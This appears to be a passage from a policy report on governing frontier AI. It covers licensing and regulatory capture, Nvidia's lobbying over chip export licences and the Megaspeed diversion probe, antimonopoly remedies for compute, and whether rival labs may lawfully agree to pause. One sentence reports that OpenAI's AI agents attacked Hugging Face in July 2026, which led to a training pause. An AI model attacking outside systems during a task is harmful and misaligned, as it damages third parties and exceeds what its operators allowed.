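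So far, the European, California and New York laws most clearly aimed at dangerous AI use compute to decide which developers must answer questions. American export controls use the chokepoints mainly to decide which countries' companies get the chips. BIS could combine the two approaches by granting a licence only if the developer tested its model and reported the results. It already attaches conditions on volume, customers and end use to sales of chips to China. But a testing condition would apply only to developers who need an export licence, which leaves out the American companies that train most of the leading models.

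## Whether licensing protects the largest firms and whether they capture the regulator

Critics object that licences for frontier AI would make it harder for new developers to enter, which would preserve the concentration that makes oversight easy. They also object that firms this large can sway the government that licenses them. These problems are separate, because licensing could keep newcomers out even if the agency were honest, and the agency could end up serving the licensed firms even if licences were free.

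### How a licence could keep rivals out

In 2023 the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with licences for releasing them and perhaps for developing them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it. He argued that a regulator that insists on safety will therefore let the public use only a restricted service, such as a chat window, and leave the full model to the developer's own staff. The staff can study its weights, adapt it to new tasks and use it to build its successor, so the developer pulls further ahead.

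A newcomer would then need permission to build anything as good as the current best model. The board that granted permission would be, in Howard's words, "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and ambitious people would try to join it. Howard also notes that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. Those ties are a reason to check the proposals carefully, but they don't show that the proposals are wrong.

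The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Howard cites, listed five risks of rules that leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. One is regulatory capture. Two more come from "monoculture", in which thousands of products run on the same few models. One security flaw can then affect all of them, and a person whom one system wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere. The last two are that the same few companies would set the limits of acceptable speech and influence public opinion. These are reasons to worry about having few developers, even if licensing isn't the cause.

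Other critics doubt that a government could enforce licences at all. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objected in a 2023 study of global AI governance that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, warned that finding unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Howard thought volunteers could train large models together over the internet on gaming computers.

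The complaint that licensing can't be enforced is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it creates barriers to entry, because an unenforceable rule wouldn't keep anyone out. Both can be true only if licences restrict the companies that obey the law and miss everyone else. That may well happen with smaller models, but it is less likely at the frontier, because home computers on ordinary internet connections are a poor substitute for a large cluster.

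### Fees, waiting time and open models

Defenders of licensing reply that a high compute threshold exempts small developers, and that compliance costs little compared with a frontier training run. No government appears to license training runs, so there is no record of what compliance costs, and the figure used here is hypothetical. If tests, audits and lawyers cost $10 million for each model, a licence would have added 10% to the cost of training GPT-4, which Howard put at around $100 million. It would have added less than 3% to the cost of the 10²⁶-operation run in the earlier example, which was nearly $390 million at 2023 rental prices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $10 million is slightly more than it spent every two hours.

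A licence might also require enough security to keep out foreign spies, which could cost far more. If compliance cost $100 million, it would add about a quarter to the cost of the $390 million training run. That would be a significant expense for a newcomer but a negligible one for Anthropic.

Waiting could be more expensive than complying. A developer that has rented 30,000 chips at $5.60 an hour pays about $4 million a day, whether or not it has permission to start. A 90-day wait would cost:

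30,000 × 24 × 90 × $5.60 ≈ $363 million

That is almost as much as the run itself. An established developer could use the waiting chips to serve customers of its existing models, but a newcomer has no such customers. The newcomer could apply before renting the chips, but it would still lose three months in a market where a model typically stays at the frontier for only a few months, according to the OECD. A deadline for the agency's decision would probably help competition more than a lower fee.

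The exemption for small developers also shrinks over time if the threshold stays fixed. If the computation that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, then in a decade the $390 million run will cost between $12 million and $24 million, and a $10 million compliance bill will be a serious obstacle. The agency could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but safety researchers want licences because certain abilities are dangerous, and those abilities remain dangerous as they become cheaper to develop. The agency would eventually have to choose between licensing many modest developers and exempting models that it once considered dangerous.

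No threshold helps a developer that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model. The white paper suggested that developers might hold back models with potentially dangerous abilities until they could release them safely. Howard replies that an open model can never meet this standard, even if it is identical to an approved closed one, because anyone can retrain it. Safety researchers agree that anyone can retrain an open model, which is why they worry about open weights. But a licence that kept open models away from the frontier would still weaken competition, because it would remove some of the pressure on the largest firms' prices.

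Howard would instead regulate uses, with liability for people who do harm with AI and disclosure whenever someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. This would leave developers free to train and publish models, but it works badly against offenders whom the courts cannot reach. Howard also stresses how easily thieves could copy a model's weights, and Sastry and colleagues give this as one reason to start oversight earlier.

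Rising costs have also weakened Howard's objection. In 2023 he thought that any very large company, and most governments, could afford the $100 million for a model like GPT-4, so a licence might have been the main thing stopping them. Competing at the frontier now costs billions of dollars a year. A licence makes less difference if the need for compute already keeps newcomers out, as anti-monopoly writers say it does. The exception is again an open developer, such as DeepSeek, that has the compute but would lose the right to publish its models.

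Howard still held this view in June 2026, when he complained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while restricting similar work by others. He wanted to open up such research as far as possible. No licensing law was involved, so a company's voluntary safety policy can raise the same worry about unequal access.

### Easier to watch, harder to discipline

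Safety researchers claim that an agency can watch a few firms more easily than many. With the same staff, it can find out more about each one. Anti-monopoly writers claim that firms in a concentrated industry are harder to discipline. The more a government depends on a company, the more it loses by punishing it, and a richer company can spend more to avoid punishment. Both claims can be true, because an agency may know about a violation and still be unwilling to act.

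Nvidia's dealings with the American government in 2025 and 2026 are a good test because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and export licences are the main way the United States already uses chips as a lever. One company's history can refute a sweeping claim, such as that no government can discipline a dominant supplier, but it can't show how much of the company's treatment was due to its size. Nvidia's smaller rival AMD offers a partial comparison. Nvidia is also a chip supplier, whereas an AI licensing agency would mostly deal with developers.

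Capture is also hard to tell from persuasion. A company that changes an official's mind with a good argument has not captured the regulator. Capture means the regulator serves the company instead of the public, so the evidence to look for is officials who depart from their own standards or stand to gain.

### Nvidia's lobbying and the chip licences

President Trump considered splitting up Nvidia to create more competition but gave up the idea after learning that rivals could not soon match the company, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). "I found out it's not easy in that business," he said in July 2025.

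Three months earlier, the Trump administration had stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. In July he told Trump that American chips should be the global standard and that the ban was letting local rivals take over the Chinese market. Within days, Nvidia announced that the administration was reversing the ban.

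Huang's lobbying may not be the whole explanation. The United States was negotiating with China over rare-earth minerals at the time, and *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H20 controls had been a "negotiating chip" in the talks. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell in China if the government received 15% of the sales (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). The government would then forgo revenue whenever it refused a sale.

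Nvidia's clearest victory in Congress came later that year, over the GAIN AI Act. The bill, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to keep it out of the annual defence bill. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he reminded Huang that Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details.

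Lobbying on this scale is cheap for a company like Nvidia, which earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. At that rate, it takes in $5 million there in under five hours. Lobbying didn't guarantee success, but even a small chance of keeping a market that size would have justified the expense.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule put this into effect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule limits the volume and use of the chips. It also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

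Two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, objected that H200 licences would be "deeply at odds" with the policy in the export control law. In a letter published by Meeks's office, they noted that the Justice Department had recently called the chips "integral to modern military applications". That description is hard to reconcile with licences for large Chinese technology companies, even with conditions against military use. This is better evidence that the standard was bent than the timing of Huang's meetings, though it doesn't establish who was responsible.

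The public did not learn how the agency had used the rule until November 2026. Licensing records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, can legally release them. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Tencent could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* notes that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have military backing.

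An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these licences covered chips equal to roughly 5% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Chinese companies then owned a similar share, so full delivery would have about doubled their compute. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as doubting "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review".

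But very few of the chips seem to have arrived. The records list the orders as not shipped. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports of H200s had been "minimal". Nvidia says that its licences had strict conditions and that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The records also show that AMD received approvals similar to Nvidia's for sales to ByteDance and Tencent, which complicates the idea that Nvidia's size won it special treatment. AMD may have benefited from Nvidia's lobbying. Or the administration may have wanted American chips in China for its own reasons, and would have licensed them regardless of who made them.

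### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. American investigators suspected it of diverting restricted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. According to the official timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.

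So far this supports the claim that a small number of firms is easier to watch, since the investigators could go to one supplier for the records of a suspect's purchases. But a supplier knows much less about what happens after a sale than about the sale itself. Huang told the Senate that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and placed the problem "down the road from our customers' customers' customers", according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. After questioning Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, Mast said that the company's controls had probably been fit for a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

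The handling of the case after June 2025 is in dispute. In August, Teter emailed the Commerce investigators for information and wrote that Kessler had authorised him to contact them, according to a New York Times report summarised in NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The investigators refused to meet him, and some feared that the contact could compromise their work. Kessler told them to follow the rules strictly. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and hand over the case, which is now a criminal investigation. NDTV Profit adds that this sequence does not prove that Nvidia's email caused the transfer or won Nvidia favourable treatment. A criminal investigation involving its customer also seems unlikely to be a favour to Nvidia.

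The delay in restricting Megaspeed is more troubling. Commerce waited seventeen months after the inspection to put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It acted on 23 November 2026, amid heavy public criticism. Prosecutors sometimes avoid alerting a suspect, but that can't explain much of the wait, because agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive during the inspection.

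A Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. If so, the department allowed shipments to a company its own agents had been investigating.

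The Commerce and Justice Departments defend their record, saying that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling cases under Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia shares linked to the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. The Democrats have not published any findings.

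### The president and Nvidia's board

Huang resigned in November 2026 after acknowledging an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Some American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. On 17 November the chairman of Nvidia's board said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*.

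Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's CEO and took credit for it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said in an interview (Times Leader, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). His administration assured the board that Huang's return posed no national-security risk, although the FBI was still investigating the former executive. Trump owns Nvidia stock. Warren told the Senate hearing that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards a White House ballroom (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he did not think Trump expected anything in return for the reinstatement and that he did not know Trump held a stake (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen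 Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

The president pressed a private company to change its chief executive, and the company did. Huang now owes his job partly to Trump, which gives the White House influence over Nvidia. But officials who investigate Nvidia know that the president has vouched for the man who runs it. This doesn't quite fit the usual picture of capture, in which a company controls its regulator, because the dependence runs both ways. Either direction makes impartial enforcement less likely.

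Nvidia's size probably contributed to Trump's intervention, since few executives' careers affect the savings of so many voters. The company lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned. Its shares rose 31% on the day it announced his return, which helped end a seven-day fall in the S&P 500. The AI Now Institute had warned about this kind of dependence. Trump's friendship with Huang could also explain the intervention.

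### New restrictions in late 2026

On 16 November, between Huang's resignation and his return, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, so other parts of the government may have acted where Commerce had been slow. The rule soon led the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

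Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China and remote access to chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage, though these bills came through with few. None is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

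The AI Overwatch Act partly confirms limits Trump already supports. Mast introduced it in December 2025 as a bill to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Eastland says the bill now blocks sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, and Trump has repeatedly said China should not have them. The provisions on remote access and tracking are a harder test for Nvidia because they add to its duties.

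Nvidia has changed its position in response. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia's software to verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It also backed legislation to give the remote-access rule explicit legal authority.

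These events refute the strongest version of the claim about discipline, since a very large supplier with a friendly president still faces restrictions it used to oppose. The timing is less reassuring, because most of the new measures came within weeks of a scandal unrelated to routine inspections and of elections that gave Nvidia's Democratic critics majorities in both houses of the next Congress. Commerce had known about Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia had defeated Banks's earlier bill in 2025.

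The support in Congress predated the scandal. Mast's committee had advanced a chip export bill by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). For most of the year, lawmakers of both parties wanted tighter controls while the department that issued licences was approving sales confidentially.

An agency that decides case by case, in private and under a minister whom the president can instruct, gives a large firm few people to persuade. Congress is also open to lobbying, as the fate of the GAIN AI Act shows, but its members have to vote in public. An AI licensing law could set firm limits in the statute, require the agency to publish each approval with its reasons, and let a second body review its decisions. Mast released the records six months after the last approvals they covered, and only because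 he chose to use his power as chairman.

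## Whether breaking up or spreading compute would weaken oversight

Anti-monopoly writers would sooner change the market than trust an agency to stand up to very large firms. The safety side worries that their remedies would undo what makes oversight possible:

1. Breaking up firms, or opening up access to compute, would let more developers train frontier models.
2. A regulator with the same staff would learn less about each developer.
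3. More rivals would race harder and take less care.
4. A developer with close rivals has little slack, meaning time it can give up without losing its position, so it is less able to stop when a model looks dangerous.
5. The remedies would therefore make frontier AI harder to watch and harder to halt.

Aguirre comes close to this argument, but only conditionally. He writes that if society should slow AI down to deal with its risks, using antitrust to increase competition "might be counterproductive". He also warns that a more concentrated industry could hold too much power and capture its regulator, and he leaves open which market structure is best.

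The third premise has firmer defenders. "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which Aguirre cites, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each choosing how many precautions to skip. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so a compute register might speed up the race if its contents leaked to competitors. But this is a mathematical model, and we can't infer from it how much difference a sixth or seventh real company would make.

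A race needs only two competitors, so if a handful of AI developers are already racing hard, adding a few more may not make things much worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the others do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the present danger on "a handful of unencumbered tech companies in an outright race".

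The leading developers also have some room to delay training. OpenAI paused part of its training after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic's chief executive said in a post on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). But these are two of the strongest developers, their delays lasted weeks, and a company trying to catch up might not pause at all.

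The number of developers matters more for a voluntary halt by everyone. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise to stop, the chance that all of them do is 59% (0.9⁵) with five developers and 35% with ten. Real decisions aren't independent, since one defection would probably cause others, but an agreement among more developers still has more ways to fail.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

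Any of this counts against anti-monopoly remedies only if the first premise holds, that they would produce more frontier developers. Sitaraman and Narechania set out the main remedies in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They would keep antitrust suits but rely mostly on rules set in advance, because American courts have made such suits hard to win. A company that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out of the market must show that the rival could later recoup its losses. The Supreme Court also rejected a claim by internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service cheaply, holding that AT&T had no duty to sell to them at all.

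By the time a lawsuit ends, the market may have changed too much to restore. In AI, private victims may also hesitate to sue because the defendant could be their chip or cloud supplier. These are good reasons to act early, but they don't show that an agency will write good rules or enforce them. Nvidia's dealings with the Commerce Department give some reason to doubt that one will.

Setting rules in advance also has a safety advantage, because lawmakers can write security conditions into the same statute that opens up a market. By contrast, Aguirre notes that slowing AI development would typically fall outside an antitrust authority's mandate.

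The remedies would affect owners, sites and developers differently:

| Remedy | Owners of compute | Large sites | Frontier developers | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating cloud from model development | Same | Same | Same at first | Helps, by creating independent records |
| Duty to serve customers on equal terms | Same | Same | Perhaps more | Small, if safety conditions come first |
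| Limits on exclusive deals | Same | Same | Perhaps more | Small; spreads records over more clouds |
| Splitting a company's data centres in two | More | Same | More only if both halves train models | A few more firms to supervise |
| Public compute | A few more | A few more | Few at present scale | Small; government sees the work directly |

### Separating cloud from model development

A 1906 American law barred railways from carrying goods from companies they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own freight. Sitaraman and Narechania propose a similar rule that would make cloud companies give up their AI model businesses. They prefer this to policing how a company treats its rivals, because an inspector can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden line of business.

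If Google had to part with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, it could keep the chips and rent them to the laboratory. The chip owners, sites and frontier developers would be the same as before, but two companies with different interests would each keep records of DeepMind's training runs. Heim and colleagues' plan to use cloud providers as intermediaries depends on providers being independent of developers in this way.

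Aguirre offers some evidence that integration hides information regulators need. Less is known about Google's own chips than about those Nvidia sells to others. He also cites research suggesting that vertically integrated firms find it easier to avoid tax, and he thinks they may also find it easier to avoid reporting duties in AI. But he says an integrated company may find it easier to meet strict cybersecurity rules, so regulators would have to make sure that security didn't suffer when a laboratory left such a company.

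A rule for cloud companies would create an independent record keeper for more than a third of the compute that Epoch AI attributed to five leading developers in December 2025. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, whose parent companies both rent out compute, used about 2.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The rule would not cover Meta, which trains models but has no cloud business.

### Equal terms and exclusive deals

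Non-discrimination rules are a milder alternative, close to the common-carrier duties that Vipra and Myers West suggest. Sitaraman and Narechania would require cloud providers to publish uniform prices and accept every customer. They would extend similar duties to chip designers and manufacturers while chips are scarce. They admit that such rules are harder to enforce than separation, partly because customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

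Requiring compute providers to serve every developer on equal terms could add frontier developers, but probably not many, because a newcomer would still need hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run. A more serious problem is that this duty would conflict with a safety rule that requires providers to turn some customers away. Lawmakers can avoid the conflict by deciding which rule applies first. For example, they could require providers to refuse developers that don't meet the safety conditions and offer equal terms to all the others.

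Sitaraman and Narechania themselves see the bottleneck's value for regulation. They suggest that governments could make cloud or model providers liable for harmful uses, so that providers screen their customers, or could require a licence for everyone who uses those services. Safety researchers could have proposed the same measures. As the proposal shows, someone can oppose private control of a chokepoint without having to support removing it.

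They would also make it easier to move work between clouds, for example through a common programming interface. This would help developers split a training run between providers, but it would also help regulators combine the providers' records.

Limits on exclusive deals would probably change less than either side expects. Barnett (2026) finds that developers typically work with several platforms on non-exclusive terms, and sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage. A ban on exclusivity would protect these arrangements if the largest companies later tried to end them, but would change little for regulators.

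### Splitting companies up

In a 2022 article for Verfassungsblog, Belfield and Hua argue that compute makes it practical to break up a company or spread its resources. They compare compute with two other sources of market power, data and talent. The value of data depends on how unusual, accurate and recent it is and on what its subjects have agreed to, so it is hard for an authority to say how much data makes a company dominant. Forcing a company to share data may also breach privacy law. Researchers transferred to a new company can resign. An authority can count chips and data centres and transfer them to another company, and they will stay there.

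A 2023 version of the Verfassungsblog article gives the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. Splitting Amazon's 26% share of the cloud market in half would lower the concentration index from about 1,360 to about 1,020, but the data centres would keep the same locations, chips and power connections.

The properties of compute that help a safety regulator would also help a competition authority. Both need to know who holds how many chips, and neither can learn it from cloud revenue. A chip registry like the one Sastry and colleagues propose would give a competition authority much better figures than it has now. The registry wouldn't settle every case, because Nvidia's power also comes from its software, which nobody can count or divide like chips.

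Breaking up a company that trains models could add a frontier developer. Half of Google's roughly five million H100-equivalents would be enough for about eighty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, so if each half of the company received part of the laboratory, both could compete at the frontier. An authority could avoid this by dividing the cloud business and leaving the laboratory whole. The safety side's argument is therefore more relevant to how a company is broken up than to whether it should be.

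The suppliers matter more for oversight, because a worldwide count of chips has to start with the companies that make them. Splitting Nvidia in two would hardly affect the count, since TSMC could still make both companies' chips. Having more companies able to make advanced chips would affect it, but governments are pursuing this mainly through subsidies. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to semiconductor programmes, according to Sitaraman and Narechania. In Japan, eight large companies and the government are backing Rapidus, a new manufacturer that aims to make very advanced chips by 2027, according to Aguirre. These policies are meant to secure supply, but they could weaken the supplier chokepoint more than the antitrust remedies discussed here. Oversight would lose little if the new factories joined a registry.

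### Public compute

A public option is a service that government provides alongside private ones. Sitaraman and Narechania argue that a public option for cloud computing would put some pressure on private prices and give researchers affordable computing, regardless of what the largest companies thought of their work. They also suggest a cooperative cloud owned by universities, non-profits and government. The existing programmes are much smaller than the industry they are meant to offset.

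The main American effort to spread compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers computing, data and software. It relied partly on donations, with Nvidia pledging $30 million of technology and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credit. Anthropic spent about as much as those two pledges combined on compute and infrastructure every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

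California's frontier AI law, which set the state's 10²⁶ threshold, also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. The law didn't specify the cluster's capacity or fund any machines, so CalCompute can't yet be compared with a private cluster.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to build up to five "AI gigafactories" with private partners, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. If one such chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, each site would have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, a little less than Colossus 1 and half of what Anthropic rented at Project Rainier at the end of 2025. All five sites together would have the equivalent of about 1.25 million, slightly more than Anthropic was then using in total.

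A target like this goes out of date quickly. Five gigafactories would have equalled about 8% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world's stock keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI's data suggest it has, the same five would equal less than 1% two years later.

Even so, one site with 250,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about twelve days, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. The gigafactories could therefore create new frontier developers if the Commission gave a whole site to one project. That project should be comparatively easy to oversee, because a public funder can make safety tests a condition of access. NAIRR divides its resources among many researchers, so it creates more users of compute but no frontier developers.

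Sastry and colleagues' worry that public money may strengthen the large cloud companies applies to NAIRR. Sitaraman and Narechania found it unclear whether a full-scale version would run its own machines or buy services from those companies, and warned that buying them would entrench the oligopoly. The donations to the pilot support this warning, since researchers who learn to work on Nvidia's and Microsoft's systems may later pay to stay on them. A publicly owned machine avoids the cloud companies, but it will almost certainly still contain chips from Nvidia or one of its few rivals. Public compute can therefore reduce dependence on cloud companies without weakening the supplier chokepoint, but for the same reason it does little to reduce the suppliers' market power.

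### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law affects safety most directly when developers want to act together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development. According to Holland & Knight, he proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators lasting access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, possibly including limits on training compute. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement worldwide.

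A company can admit evaluators without asking its rivals, and Anthropic has promised to admit them. Agreeing with rivals to limit production is legally dangerous because cartels do the same. Concentration makes such agreements easier, whatever their purpose, since a few firms can more easily reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Aguirre recounts that makers of computer memory, including Samsung, Hynix and Micron, ran a price-fixing cartel between 1998 and 2002 that led to more than $730 million in American criminal fines. Those three companies now make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

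America's Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could condemn a joint pause by AI labs outright. Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

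The risk depends on how developers organise the pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four versions of a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities and stop work when a model fails:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so Felstead sees little legal risk, but nothing holds the others to the pause.
- Developers promise each other to stop. This is the riskiest version, because they are agreeing to limit output.
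- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests. This is easier to defend, although one developer's failed test would still stop its rivals' work.
- The law requires developers to test and stop. Obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem disappears.

Features that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for defectors, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for joint research, but Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) points out that the statute that does this doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. He would amend it to allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger and open to review. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan.

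European law gives more explicit room for a justification. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty. Article 101(1) bans agreements that restrict competition. It covers foreign companies that do business in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

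- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- it restricts competition no more than it has to;
- it doesn't let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Joint safety tests could meet these conditions fairly easily, because the companies would still decide what to build and when to sell it. A pause by every frontier developer would have more trouble meeting them. It would need to cover only the dangerous kind of model and end once the danger was under control. The last condition would be the hardest to meet, because the companies would have stopped competing to build better models of that kind, although they could still compete with their existing ones.

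Hua and Belfield conclude that these forms of cooperation should not raise serious legal concerns if they are carefully designed. They suggest either keeping an agreement outside the ban or making sure it qualifies for the exemption. In their Verfassungsblog article, they also warn that a badly structured agreement on security features for AI chips could exclude new entrants.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company was already discussing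 safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse".

The critics are probably right that antitrust law allows developers to talk to each other about safety. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers therefore take little legal risk when they warn each other about a dangerous capability, but much more if they also agree to stop building models that have it.

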